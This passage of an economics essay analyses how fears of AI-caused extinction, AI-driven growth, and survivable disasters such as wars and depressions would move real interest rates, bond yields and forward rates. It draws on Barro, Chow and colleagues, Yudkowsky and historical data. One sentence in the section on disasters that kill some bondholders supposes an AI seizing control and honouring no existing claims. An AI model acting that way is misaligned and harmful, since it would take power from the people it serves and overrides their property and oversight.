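In the forum post, Chow and colleagues also calculate how large the effect could be. They smooth a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra into a yearly chance of transformative AI of 2% until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. They assume that when it arrives, there is a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year. With ρ = 1% and γ = 1, the 30-year real rate is 5.9% under these assumptions, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI is impossible.

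Most of that increase comes from expected growth. The extinction hazard in this example averages about 0.5% a year, so by itself it would add only about half a point. If AI were certain to be unaligned, the hazard would average 3.3% and the 30-year rate would be 6.3%. If it were certain to be aligned, the rate would be 5.8%. The two rates are close because a distant bond's payoff is worth nothing after extinction and little after very rapid growth. Ten years of 30% growth multiplies consumption by almost fourteen, and with γ = 1 an extra unit is then worth only about a fourteenth as much.

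### Who lends, and who bets

If everybody fears extinction, it is not obvious who would lend at the new rate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, raised this problem in a comment on the post. People might want large loans that fall due after the expected extinction, but lenders who also expected it might refuse to make them, causing supply and demand to collapse together.

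The standard reply, repeated in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that rates rise until people are willing to lend. An example from Chow and colleagues shows that borrowers would agree to such a rate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and that survivors will have the same income as now. A person who borrows $10 at zero interest expects to repay only $5 on average, so they want to borrow. At 100% interest, they expect to repay $10 on average, because they have a 50% chance of repaying $20, and they are indifferent. A lender with the same beliefs is also indifferent at 100%. Below that rate, everyone would want to borrow and nobody would want to lend.

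The rate can also change without any new loans, because somebody has to own the bonds that already exist. Suppose all the owners of the ten-year bond come to believe overnight in an extinction hazard of 1% a year. They have no reason to trade with each other, but none of them would pay more than 67.30 for a bond that was worth 74.41 the day before.

Yudkowsky's example is harder for the theory because it assumes certainty. If everyone knew that the world would end in 2030, a loan due in 2031 would be worth nothing, and no interest rate would attract a lender. Loans due before the end would keep their value if consumption stayed the same. Growiec and Prettner similarly find that when individuals know the extinction date, their discount rate before that date reflects only the risk of dying earlier. Extinction adds smoothly to yields only when its date is uncertain.

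Yudkowsky's main objection is that if only a few people foresee extinction, they may not be able to profit from betting on it. A trader who foresees a poor harvest can buy wheat early and profit when everyone else learns of it. These purchases raise the price in advance, which is how markets come to reflect information that most people don't have. A trader who foresees extinction can bet against bonds, but the bet pays only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the winnings. Yudkowsky thinks they probably won't in the case of AI, though an approaching asteroid might be different because people could agree on its path.

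The bet could be profitable if opinion changed in time. Chow and colleagues describe a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds that loses about 20% of its value for each percentage-point rise in rates, so a three-point rise would reduce it by about 60%. But a reader who looked into the trade commented on the LessWrong copy of the post, *AGI and the EMH*, that borrowing shares in the fund to sell them had cost between 4% and 6.44% a year. (EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect all public information.) At those fees, a trader who is right about the danger but ten years early could lose most of the gain.

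Chow and colleagues acknowledge that extinction might come before the market corrects itself. They reply that this objection requires believing both that the catastrophe will be very sudden and that markets work poorly. They add that people who expect extinction can benefit even if no one else agrees with them, by borrowing now and spending the money or giving it to AI safety research. That is sound advice for an individual, but *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, a reply posted that April, points out that no individual can consume enough to change the interest rate.

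A simple case shows the size of the problem. If γ is 1 and people differ only in their beliefs about extinction, the π in the bond price is the wealth-weighted average of everyone's π. Suppose the people who own 1% of all wealth put the extinction hazard at 10% a year and everyone else puts it at zero. The rate then rises by 0.1 percentage points. The worried group also spends its wealth faster than others do, so its influence on the rate shrinks with every year that humanity survives.

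Yudkowsky's objection is therefore consistent with the extinction term, which implies that widespread fear of extinction would raise real interest rates. But it undermines the inference from a low yield to a low risk, because a few well-informed traders cannot be relied on to move the market price.

### Saving for the futures in which one survives

A commenter on *AGI and the EMH* argues that people facing extinction should plan for the futures in which it does not happen. The commenter compares this to "playing to your outs" in card games, where losing players sometimes assume the next card will be the one they need because their choice makes no difference otherwise. People who planned this way would keep saving, and interest rates would not rise.

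In the commenter's example, Alice and Bob agree that there is a 50% chance the Earth will explode tomorrow. Bob offers Alice $1 million today for her $1.5 million holiday home, which she would hand over the day after tomorrow. By one calculation, Alice gains $250,000 on average, because she receives the $1 million for certain and has only a 50% chance of giving up the house. By another, she loses $250,000 on average, because the deal leaves her $500,000 poorer if the world survives and makes no difference if everyone dies.

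The second calculation is correct only if Alice gets nothing out of the million before the explosion. As the commenter says, that is nearly true over one day, because she could do little more than throw an enormous party. Over several years, though, she could benefit from the money before the explosion by working less or traveling more.

Another reader gave a longer example, in which Alice has $5 million to spend over fifty years, the interest rate is zero, and there is a 50% chance that the world will end in five years. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), her best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that, instead of $100,000 throughout. The reader noted that this hardly improves her expected wellbeing. The gain is equivalent to spending about $103,000 a year throughout instead of $100,000.

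Alice wants to spend 82% more in the early years, and if everybody wanted the same, the rate would have to rise a long way to stop them. But she loses little by ignoring the danger. For small risks, the loss from ignoring them falls roughly with the square of the risk, so a tenth of the risk would mean about a hundredth of the loss. Someone who never adjusts their pension contributions for an extinction hazard of 1% a year therefore loses very little, and if most people never adjust, the rate does not move.

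Other readers doubted that extra spending would be worth much to them. One had already bought most of what money could provide and now wanted a long life and the chance to see their grandchildren. In the model, this resembles a high γ, which means that the value of each extra unit of present consumption falls quickly. With γ = 4, Alice would want to spend only 19% more per year before the danger than after it, whereas with γ = 1 she would want to spend twice as much. But a high γ also makes people less responsive to interest, so it takes the same rise in the rate as with γ = 1 to keep their spending unchanged. Bond prices would therefore still reflect their fear, even if their spending showed little sign of it.

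### Money that buys safety

The derivation assumes that savings can't affect whether humanity survives. If they can, a dollar saved until the dangerous period could be worth far more than the goods it buys. *On AI and interest rates*, a reply to Chow and colleagues from the same month, suggests that readily available money could become extremely valuable at a critical moment. People who expected this would save more, and the rate could fall.

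The value of safety is large. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from figures implying that people would each pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, more than a year's output per person. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified, even if future generations are given no weight.

The same figures show why this gives an individual little reason to save. At $100,000 for each percentage point, setting aside $1,000 for safety is worth its cost to the saver only if it reduces the chance of extinction by at least one in ten thousand, which almost nobody can expect. The benefit goes mostly to other people, so a government has a much stronger reason to spend than a private saver. If a government borrows to pay for safety work, that pushes rates up.

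Research and political agreement take years, and a reader of *AGI and the EMH* doubted that even $100 billion could achieve much if it arrived a week before extinction. Anyone who thinks money can reduce the danger therefore has reason to spend it early, as Chow and colleagues recommend, and early spending raises the rate. The objection holds for people who expect the danger to last long enough for money to help, and the best opportunities to come late in that period. Some wealthy donors may expect this, but it would take many of them to lower the yield on government debt.

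Growiec and Prettner are more pessimistic about prevention. They argue that the more people fear extinction, the more they discount the future, which makes long-term investments less attractive, including investments in safety. The exception is measures that people believe will work, because these reduce the hazard and therefore people's impatience.

### People who do not act on the danger

Human extinction has never happened, and Growiec and Prettner suggest that people dismiss the risk for that reason, however high it really is. The interest rate depends on the π that people believe in. Even those who accept the danger may not connect it with their savings. Studies of patients and others who expected to die early can partly show whether people save less when they expect shorter lives.

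An extinction risk that added one percentage point to people's discount rates would be hard to detect in individual behaviour, because estimates of those rates differ by much more than that. Growiec and Prettner cite an analysis of many experiments in which adults discounted the future at an average of 33% a year, with wide variation between studies, whereas economists who model whole economies typically use about 5%.

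Chow and colleagues concede that rates would not respond if everyone failed to see the danger, but they argue that households can be short-sighted as long as financial markets are not, and cite a model with that combination. This argument is more convincing for a growth boom than for extinction, because it relies on traders to make up for households' neglect. Traders who foresee a boom can expect to be alive and better paid when it comes, but those who foresee extinction have less reason to act. Yudkowsky imagines that, a week before the end, the best-informed bond traders would take time off to be with their families and leave their positions alone, since a correct bet would pay them nothing and they could lose their jobs over a wrong one.

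### When technology sets the return on capital

The calculations so far hold the path of consumption fixed, as Chow and colleagues do for simplicity. In a real economy, people who want to save less can consume more today and build fewer factories. How much this weakens the effect on the interest rate depends on how the return on capital responds.

In the extreme case, suppose technology fixes the return on capital at 4% a year in the futures where people survive, however much capital there is. Bonds must then also yield 4%, whatever people believe about extinction, because otherwise everyone would hold only the asset that paid more. With ρ = 1% and γ = 2, and ignoring volatility, the equation r = ρ + π + γg implies that consumption grows by 1.5% a year if nobody fears extinction. If π rises to 1%, r stays at 4%, so growth falls to 1%. The fear lowers saving and growth but leaves bond yields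 unchanged, so an economist could not detect it from yields alone.

Most economists think that capital earns less as more of it accumulates, so lower saving raises its return, though this can take many years. Suppose a third of national income goes to capital, which earns 10% a year, of which 6 points cover wear and tear. For the return to rise by one point, the capital stock must fall about 13% below its previous path. If investment stayed a fifth below its old path, that would take roughly fifteen years. At first, short rates would barely move and the ten-year yield would rise by only about 0.4 points, while forward rates for more distant years would rise by nearly the full point.

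In practice the adjustment would probably be faster, because people cannot turn factories and houses back into consumer goods. If everyone wants to consume more and own less, the price of existing capital falls at once, and its return to a new buyer rises. When conversion is impossible, yields rise by the full π immediately, as they do when consumption is fixed. The response of actual bond yields should lie between the two extremes.

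The fear of extinction gives firms no reason of their own to borrow less, because extinction would end a factory's revenue and the company's debt together. A factory that is worth building at a given interest rate if humanity survives is still worth building at that rate when there is some chance that humanity will not. Firms might borrow less if they feared obsolescence instead. A commenter on *On AI and interest rates* imagines companies cancelling new factories because they expect AI to make the factories obsolete within five years, which would reduce the demand for loans and lower the rate. This is a good reason to doubt that AI must raise rates.

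## When the two effects cancel in a bond price

People who fear a catastrophe seldom know whether anyone would survive it, so the safe rate has to reflect both possibilities at once. Each risk multiplies the price of a safe bond by its own factor. The rate comes from the logarithm of the price, so the two terms simply add:

**r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ² − p(E[(1 − b)^(−γ)] − 1) + π.**

Barro's 2005 working paper, *Rare Events and the Equity Premium*, gives the same equation in different notation. He wrote it a year before he published his study of the sixty disasters. The paper distinguishes a slump like the Great Depression, in which people keep their property, from an end of the world, such as all-out nuclear war or an asteroid collision. Chow and colleagues also combine extinction and consumption risk in one formula, but their risk term covers only ordinary volatility and is too small to offset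 much.

Barro used the equation to answer Mehra and Prescott's point about nuclear war. Such a war might cause human extinction or a disaster that people survive, so the net effect of fearing one on real interest rates is ambiguous.

Except where a source is named, the numbers below are illustrations calculated from the equation, not published estimates.

### The break-even ratio

The two catastrophe terms cancel when

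π/p = E[(1 − b)^(−γ)] − 1.

The right side is how many percentage points the safe rate falls for each point of p. Each point of π raises the rate by one point, so for the rate to stay where it was, the probability of extinction must equal the probability of a survivable disaster multiplied by the right side.

| Loss of consumption (b) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
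| 30% | 0.43 | 1.04 | 3.16 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 3.00 | 15.00 |

With a 30% loss and γ = 2, the two effects cancel when extinction and a disaster are about equally likely. In Barro's example, with a 50% loss and γ = 3, they cancel when extinction is seven times as likely as a disaster. He concludes that when both probabilities rise, the safe rate falls unless the probability of extinction rises by more than seven times as much as the probability of a disaster.

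The break-even point may be easier to understand as the share of all catastrophes that would end in extinction. If every survivable disaster causes the same loss b, this share is 1 − (1 − b)^γ. At γ = 1 it equals b, so with a 30% loss the two effects cancel if 30% of catastrophes end in extinction. For the same loss, the share is 51% at γ = 2 and 76% at γ = 4.

Two economists could therefore agree about the risks but disagree about whether they raise or lower the safe rate, because they assume different values of γ. Suppose extinction and a 30% loss each have a yearly chance of 1%. The safe rate rises by 0.57 percentage points at γ = 1, hardly changes at γ = 2, and falls by 2.16 points at γ = 4.

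The break-even ratio is higher when disasters vary in size. With the sizes of Barro's sixty disasters and γ = 4, each percentage point of disaster probability p lowers the rate by about 6.7 points, so extinction would have to make up 87% of all catastrophes for the two effects to cancel. Recursive preferences lower the ratio. With γ = 4, a 30% loss and an elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS) of one, the ratio falls from 3.16 to 1.25, and the break-even share falls from 76% to 56%. This assumes that extinction risk enters the model as extra impatience.

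The condition also applies to Chen's model, in which an AI "singularity" either kills everyone or leaves the typical household with 25% less to consume. With the model's risk aversion of 4, the possibility of a singularity lowers the safe rate unless more than 68% of singularities end in extinction. At 20%, the highest share in his table, a 1% yearly chance of a singularity lowers the safe rate by about 1.5 percentage points, because the risk of lower consumption reduces the rate by much more than the risk of extinction raises it.

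### A thirty-year bond

Andrews and Farboodi write the price of a bond that makes one payment in the distant future as the product of two factors. The first is the probability that humanity still exists when the payment is due. The second is the average value of a unit of consumption on that date if humanity survives. A lasting loss of consumption changes only the second factor. For both kinds of catastrophe, it matters whether the event happens before the bond matures, but not in which year.

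If investors see a 10% chance of extinction within thirty years, the price of a thirty-year bond falls by 10%. This adds −ln(0.9)/30, or about 0.35 percentage points, to its annual yield.

Now suppose they fear a lasting 30% loss of consumption, also with a 10% chance. At γ = 2, a unit of consumption after the loss is worth 2.04 times as much, so the bond's price rises by a factor of 0.9 + 0.1 × 2.04 = 1.104, and the yield falls by 0.33 percentage points. At γ = 4, the price rises by a factor of 1.316, and the yield falls by 0.92 percentage points.

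If investors fear both events and at most one can happen, the chance of neither is 80%. At γ = 2, the price is then multiplied by 0.8 + 0.1 × 2.04 = 1.004.

| Belief about the next thirty years | Change in yield, γ = 2 (points) | Change in yield, γ = 4 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of extinction | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| 10% chance of a lasting 30% loss | −0.33 | −0.92 |
| 10% chance of each | −0.01 | −0.65 |
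| 30% chance of each | −0.04 | −1.67 |

(Adding the first two effects at γ = 2 gives +0.02 instead of −0.01. That would be right if the two events were independent.)

In the last row, investors at γ = 2 think that one kind of catastrophe or the other is more likely than not before the bond matures, yet the bond's yield differs by only 0.04 points from what it would be if they feared neither. The thirty-year yield often moves by more than this in a day. An ordinary yield therefore doesn't show whether investors fear neither catastrophe or have large fears of both.

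At γ = 4, equal chances of extinction and of the loss no longer cancel, and it takes a 32% chance of extinction to offset a 10% chance of the loss. Faster expected growth can also make up the difference. If investors see a 10% chance of each catastrophe but expect consumption to grow by an extra 0.16 points a year if neither happens, the growth term adds 0.65 points and the yield returns to its original level. People who expect AI to bring either a boom or a disaster might easily hold such beliefs.

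The two effects can also cancel when no investor holds both fears. With γ = 1, the bond price depends on the wealth-weighted average of investors' beliefs. Suppose the owners of half of all wealth put the chance of extinction at 1% a year, and the owners of the other half put the chance of a 30% loss at 2.3% a year. The safe rate is then the same as if everyone expected business as usual, even though every investor fears a disaster.

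Changes in yields are ambiguous in the same way. A fall could mean that investors have become less afraid of extinction or more afraid of a depression.

### What a second asset adds

The price of a second asset can sometimes separate fear of extinction from fear of a rare disaster. Andrews and Farboodi point out that extinction makes all assets worthless together, so the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on what people expect if humanity survives.

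For example, suppose that an inflation-linked bond would pay in full after a 30% loss of consumption, while an ordinary bond would lose half its real value because the government would inflate away its debts. Both mature in thirty years, and γ is 2. If investors fear only extinction, both prices fall by the same proportion. If they see a 10% chance of each catastrophe, the inflation-linked bond costs 0.4% more than it would without these fears, and the ordinary bond costs 9.8% less. The gap between their yields widens by 0.36 percentage points, although the inflation-linked yield barely moves.

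This detects fear of the survivable disaster, but inferring fear of extinction from what remains still requires knowing γ, b and expected growth. The ratio would also change if investors expected a little more inflation.

Shares are another candidate. In Barro's model, both risks affect the price-earnings ratio, but their effects on it cancel at a different point from their effects on the safe rate. With a 50% loss and γ = 3, the price-earnings ratio falls when the risk of the world ending rises by more than three times as much as p, but the safe rate rises only when that multiple exceeds seven. Between three and seven, both fall. In Barro's example, p rises from 1% to 1.5% a year and the risk of the world ending from zero to 2.5%. The safe rate falls from 2.6% to 1.8%, and the price-earnings ratio falls from 24.7 to 19.4.

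If the model were right, an observer who saw both bond and share prices could therefore narrow down the mix of the two fears. That is a strong assumption, because the threshold of three comes from power utility, which makes fear of a survivable disaster raise share prices. In Wachter's model, where the EIS is one, that fear lowers share prices, so a fall in them would no longer help to distinguish it from fear of extinction.

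### Disasters that kill some of the bondholders

Most imaginable catastrophes are neither a depression that everyone lives through nor the death of everyone. Suppose a disaster kills a share m of people, cuts the consumption of each survivor by b, and leaves bonds paying a share R of what they promised. A bondholder who cares only about their own consumption has a chance 1 − m of living to collect R, and each unit is then worth (1 − b)^(−γ) times as much as without the disaster. The disaster term becomes

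−p(E[(1 − m)R(1 − b)^(−γ)] − 1).

With m = 0 and R = 1, this is the ordinary disaster term. With m = 1 it is +p, the same as an extinction hazard of that size. In between, the disaster lowers the yield only if (1 − m)R is greater than (1 − b)^γ. For a 30% loss and γ = 4, this threshold is 0.24, so the disaster can still lower the yield if it kills up to 76% of people and the bond pays in full, or if everyone survives and the bond defaults on up to 76% of its value.

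A combination of smaller amounts of death and default can also reach the threshold. At γ = 4, a disaster that kills half of humanity, cuts the survivors' consumption by 30% and halves bond payments has a value of 0.5 × 0.5 × 4.16 = 1.04. A 1% yearly chance of it then lowers the yield by 0.04 points, too little to notice. At γ = 2, the same chance raises the yield by 0.49 points.

The formula gives the same result when R is zero as when m is one, so a disaster in which everyone lives but all bonds become worthless affects bond yields just as extinction does. Barro makes the same point about a general loss of property rights, in which somebody else receives the confiscated assets and total consumption does not fall. If an AI took control and left people alive but honoured no existing claims, investors who saw it coming would demand the same extra yield as if they expected to die. When default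 is unrelated to how much people consume, the effect of a partial default is proportional to the share lost, so a 1% chance of losing everything has the same effect as a 2% chance of losing half.

Survivors might also end up richer, because they would have more land and machines per person. Then b is negative. If a disaster kills 30% of people and the others consume 10% more than before, the value at γ = 4 is 0.7 × 1.1⁻⁴ = 0.48. Each percentage point of disaster probability then raises the yield by about half a percentage point, even though the bond pays in full.

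The analysis so far assumes that bondholders do not value what happens to their heirs. Growiec and Prettner find that a family line can ignore individual deaths, but they assume that the line is large enough never to die out by chance while humanity survives. That assumption is harmless in ordinary times but much less so in a disaster that kills 90% of people. Suppose four relatives care about one another as much as about themselves, and whoever survives inherits everything. If their deaths are independent, the chance that all four die is m⁴, which is 6% when the disaster kills half of humanity and 66% when it kills 90%. Replacing m with m⁴ raises the break-even share killed from 76% to 93%. Real families often live together, so their members would tend to die together, and their break-even share is probably below 93%.

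Annuities remove m from the condition for a lower yield, because the survivors divide the dead members' shares. If 90% of an annuity fund's members die and its bonds pay in full, each survivor receives ten times the promised amount. In general, the payment per survivor rises to R/(1 − m), which exactly offsets the smaller chance of surviving, so the condition becomes R > (1 − b)^γ. This holds as long as at least one member survives.

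The table shows how much the yield changes for each percentage point of the disaster's yearly probability. It uses a 30% loss for survivors, γ = 4 and a bond that pays in full.

| Share of people killed | No heirs | Family of four | Annuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3.16 | −3.16 | −3.16 |
| 50% | −1.08 | −2.90 | −3.16 |
| 76% | 0.00 | −1.78 | −3.16 |
| 90% | +0.58 | −0.43 | −3.16 |
| 99% | +0.96 | +0.84 | −3.16 |
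| 100% | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

The last column is an extreme case, because few people hold annuities that would still pay after such a disaster. But it shows how much the result depends on who owns the bonds. A disaster that kills 99% of people is nearly the same as extinction for bondholders without heirs, while for members of the fund it is no different from a depression.

### Zero consumption and no consumer

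In the column for annuities, the effect jumps from −3.16 to +1 when the last person dies. A similar jump occurs without annuities if everyone survives and b approaches one. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year and γ is 4, the safe rate falls by 0.0015 percentage points when the disaster destroys half of consumption, by 1 point when it destroys 90%, and by 16 points when it destroys 95%. As the loss approaches 100%, the rate falls without limit. If the same event kills everyone instead, the rate rises by 0.0001 points.

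Total consumption is zero or almost zero in both cases, but someone is alive to value one more unit only in the first. Because total consumption alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, a model must also include the number of people.

When both the number of survivors and their consumption shrink toward zero, the result depends on which shrinks faster. Suppose each survivor keeps a tenth of present consumption and bonds pay in full. At γ = 4, a unit of consumption is then worth 10,000 times as much to a survivor. For bondholders without heirs, the disaster has no effect on the rate if one person in 10,000 survives, or about 800,000 people worldwide. If more survive, the rate falls. At γ = 2, the break-even point is one in 100. In this model, an event that kills 99.9% of humanity and impoverishes the rest could raise or lower the safe rate, depending on γ, which economists cannot measure precisely.

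The jump is less abrupt because people cannot live on arbitrarily little. Suppose nobody can survive on less than a tenth of present consumption. As a catastrophe gets worse, it first reduces everyone's consumption to that level, and the fall in the safe rate grows. After that, it can only get worse by killing people. For bondholders without heirs, the fall in the rate then shrinks, reaches zero when one person in 10,000 is left (at γ = 4), and turns into a rise that approaches the one caused by extinction.

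Actual governments would probably stop repaying their debt long before that. If everybody survives on a tenth of present consumption and γ = 4, a bond needs to pay only one ten-thousandth of what it promised to keep its yield from rising, but a government in such a country might well pay nothing. Barro suggests that gold, diamonds and Swiss bank accounts would have served people better in the world wars than bonds or shares did. The risk of the worst survivable catastrophes may therefore raise Treasury yields, as extinction risk does, even while it makes a truly safe asset extremely valuable.

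### Cancellation at one maturity

The two effects can cancel in one bond's yield but not in another's. Suppose people expect an extinction hazard of 1% a year from the end of year 5 to the end of year 15, and none before or after. They also expect a constant 0.32% annual chance of a lasting 30% loss of consumption. With γ = 2, this disaster risk lowers yields at all maturities by 0.33 percentage points. The extinction hazard raises each bond's yield by the average hazard over the bond's life.

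| Maturity | Effect of extinction hazard (points) | Effect of survivable disaster (points) | Net change in yield (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 10 years | +0.50 | −0.33 | +0.17 |
| 15 years | +0.67 | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| 20 years | +0.50 | −0.33 | +0.17 |
| 30 years | +0.33 | −0.33 | 0.00 |

The thirty-year yield is the same as it would be if nobody feared extinction or disaster, but the five-year yield is a third of a percentage point lower and the fifteen-year yield a third of a point higher. The pattern is clearer in forward rates, which are 0.67 points higher for years 6 to 15 and 0.33 points lower for all other years.

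The extinction hazard could also rise steadily. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a case in which faster growth makes extinction more likely and the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. If consumption grows at a constant rate, the hazard then rises by the same amount every year. Suppose it starts at zero and rises by 0.02 percentage points a year. It adds 0.1 points to the ten-year yield and 0.3 to the thirty-year yield. A constant disaster risk that cancels the effect at thirty years lowers both yields by 0.3 points, so the ten-year yield ends up 0.2 points lower than it would be with neither risk.

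The shape of the yield curve helps detect the two fears only if investors expect the hazards at different times. If both hazards rise and fall together in the break-even ratio, their effects cancel at every maturity. This could happen with AI. Investors who expect a dangerous system in the 2030s may be unsure whether it would cause a depression or kill everyone, so both risks would begin on the same date.

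In the formula for forward rates that Andrews and Farboodi derive, a constant extinction hazard raises all distant forward rates by the same amount, while uncertainty about the lasting growth rate lowers them by more as the horizon lengthens, because an error in the growth rate compounds. The slope of forward rates can therefore distinguish extinction risk from uncertainty about growth. But the formula has no term for rare disasters, and a constant yearly risk of a survivable disaster would lower all forward rates equally, so it would look like a lower extinction hazard.

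Recovery can make the two risks distinguishable in bond yields even when they cover the same years. Suppose that between years 5 and 15 there is a 10% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves consumption 30% lower in year 15, and that only one can happen. At γ = 4, the fifteen-year yield falls by 1.31 points. If consumption would be fully back on its old path by year 30, the survivable disaster has no effect on the thirty-year bond, because its owner would be no poorer when it pays than without the disaster. Extinction is permanent, so the thirty-year yield rises by 0.35 points. The forward rate for years 16 to 30 rises by two points because survivors of the disaster would expect to grow richer as they recovered. Extinction risk alone would leave that forward rate unchanged, because the risk ends by year 15 and so lowers both bond prices by the same proportion.

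## Evidence from past wars, depressions and pandemics

The effect of survivable disasters on interest rates depends on how often they happen (p), how much consumption they destroy (b) and how much of their promised payments bonds still deliver (R). Historical records give estimates of all three. They also show how real rates moved during and after disasters, but these rates are hard to interpret because governments often controlled prices and interest rates at those times.

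### Counting disasters

Barro's list of sixty disasters was based on output data, some of it poor. The economic historian Angus Maddison, who compiled the data, had filled gaps with guesses. He assumed, for example, that Belgian output moved in step with French output in both world wars, and that Mexican output grew smoothly through a revolution and civil war. Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, replaced many of these figures and collected new ones for consumer spending, which is closer to the C in the saver's condition. They count a crisis whenever consumer spending or output per person falls by at least 10% from a peak to the next low point, however many years that takes. Their series end in 2006.

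| | Consumption | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 24 | 36 |
| Crises | 95 | 152 |
| Yearly chance that a crisis begins | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Same, counting only falls of 15% or more | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Average fall | 22% | 21% |
| Average years from peak to low point | 3.6 | 3.5 |

The yearly chance of a crisis starting is the number of crises divided by the number of years in which a country was not already in one. For consumption, that is 95 divided by 2,620.

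World War II did the most damage. Consumption fell by 68% in Taiwan, 64% in Greece and Japan, and 58% in France. Consumption can fall sharply in wartime even when output doesn't. British output rose slightly in both world wars, but consumption fell by 17% each time because the government used so much of what the country produced.

Wars account for most of the disaster term. With γ = 3.5, the value that Barro and Ursúa need to explain the return on shares, the consumption crises in their data imply a disaster term of 10.5 percentage points. Excluding crises in countries that were fighting a war leaves 66 of the 95 crises but reduces the term to 2.4 points. A saver who expects future disasters to resemble depressions rather than world wars therefore has much less reason to accept a low return on safe bonds.

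The worst disasters tend to interrupt data collection. Malaysia and Singapore have consumption data from 1900 but none for most of World War II. Barro and Ursúa exclude such countries because including only their peaceful years would make disasters look rarer than they were.

### How much people recover

Measuring from peak to low point treats every loss as permanent. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2010) uses the same consumption data from 1890 onward to estimate how much of the loss lasts. In its statistical model, a disaster can temporarily push consumption below its long-run path, shift the path itself, or both. The model estimates when each disaster began and ended, instead of relying on a fixed threshold.

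By one estimate, a country has a 2.8% chance each year of entering a disaster, which lasts about six years on average and reduces consumption by about 30%. People eventually regain about half of that loss. Losses vary widely between countries. The lasting loss from World War II was only about 7% in France, whereas South Korea lost 48% in a single long disaster that covered both World War II and the Korean War.

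If every disaster were of average size and the whole loss were permanent, a 2.8% yearly chance of disaster would lower the safe rate by 8.9 percentage points at γ = 4. The effect would be closer to 2.6 points for a bond that pays decades later, because only the half of the loss that lasts would count.

Disasters also tend to hit many countries at once. Nakamura and colleagues put the yearly chance of a worldwide disaster at 3.7%, and a country's chance of being drawn in when one occurs at 62%. A country's chance of entering a disaster alone is 0.6% a year. Savers who lend abroad for protection may therefore find their borrowers in trouble too.

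The United States has had no disaster since the Great Depression in these estimates, but this is weak evidence that it is safer than other countries. In the model, a randomly chosen country has a 12% chance of going 72 years without a disaster, and there is a 60% chance that at least one of the 24 countries would do so.

### Low rates in wartime America

Barro used the same kind of fear to explain why real interest rates in the United States stayed low during World War II, when heavy government borrowing should have pushed them up. He suggested that people thought a disaster had become more likely. Treasury bills paid about 0.375% a year between 1942 and 1947, while consumer prices rose by 37% in total, so an investor who kept reinvesting in bills lost about a quarter of their purchasing power.

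However, the Federal Reserve set that rate, not savers. It had committed to buying bills at 0.375%, and it kept long-term government bond yields at or below 2.5% until 1951. If savers had wanted a higher return, the Federal Reserve would have bought the bills they refused to hold.

The timing also fits Barro's explanation badly. The real return on bills was about −3% a year from 1942 to 1945, but about −10% a year in the two years after the war. Price controls explain part of the difference, because they held back inflation until the government lifted them, so the true wartime return was probably lower than −3%. A fixed interest rate and delayed inflation would produce this pattern regardless of what people feared.

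Rationing gave Americans another reason to save. Barro and Ursúa compare it to a tax on consumption during a crisis. When people cannot buy a car or more meat at any legal price, their spare money is worth more after the war than during it, so they accept a low rate to lend it. The prospect of rationing also makes bonds less attractive before a war, because they may pay out when there is little to buy. A low rate during a war with rationing therefore doesn't show how much people valued safe bonds beforehand.

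The war would have been a good test if interest rates had been set freely. American consumption stayed fairly stable, so rates would have reflected fear of a disaster more than the effects of an actual one.

### Bills and bonds during disasters abroad

Barro and Ursúa have data on government bills or similar short-term assets for 58 of the consumption crises they study. The median real return in these crises was −2.3% a year and the mean was −5.1%, compared with a long-run average of about 1%.

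These figures confirm to some extent that disasters lower the safe rate, but they show the effect of being in a disaster, whereas the disaster term describes the fear of one that has not begun. During a disaster, people may expect consumption to fall further, and they are much less sure about the future. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation of yearly consumption growth during a disaster is about 12%. At γ = 4, the ordinary precautionary term, ½γ²σ², is then 11.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 when σ is 2%.

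Unexpected inflation is another possible cause of the low returns. Median inflation was 6.6% a year in the consumption crises, compared with 4.2% over long periods. If savers did not foresee the extra inflation, their real returns were lower than they had expected. Barro and Ursúa doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people would have to keep underestimating inflation during a crisis they could see.

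Some of the worst returns may also be errors. In Peru in 1989, prices rose 29-fold while bank deposits officially paid 1,100% a year. If that means deposits grew 12-fold, savers lost 58% in real terms. If it means 92% a month, compounded, their money grew about 2,500-fold, far more than prices did. Barro and Ursúa think such mistakes usually make real returns look too low.

A low return during a disaster is also different from a loss when the disaster begins. The holder of a three-month bill loses a large amount only if prices jump or the government defaults within those three months, and can then reinvest at the market rate. The owner of a long bond with fixed payments bears all the inflation until the bond matures, so its R is usually lower.

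Past losses on bills have usually been too small to reverse the effect. At the median return of −2.3%, a saver who kept reinvesting in bills through a crisis of average length lost about 8%, while average consumption fell by 22%. At γ = 4, fear of a disaster with that fall in consumption makes a bond more attractive as long as the bond would keep more than 37% of its promised value.

The German hyperinflation of 1923 made existing bonds and bills almost worthless. The German bond series that Barro and Ursúa use starts in 1924, so its average return of 4.0% leaves out the bondholders' losses. Their German bill series goes back to 1870 and has an average real return of −1.5% a year, compared with −0.6% in France, 1.8% in Britain and 2.0% in the United States. A long history of American bills therefore understates how much governments' lenders can lose in a disaster.

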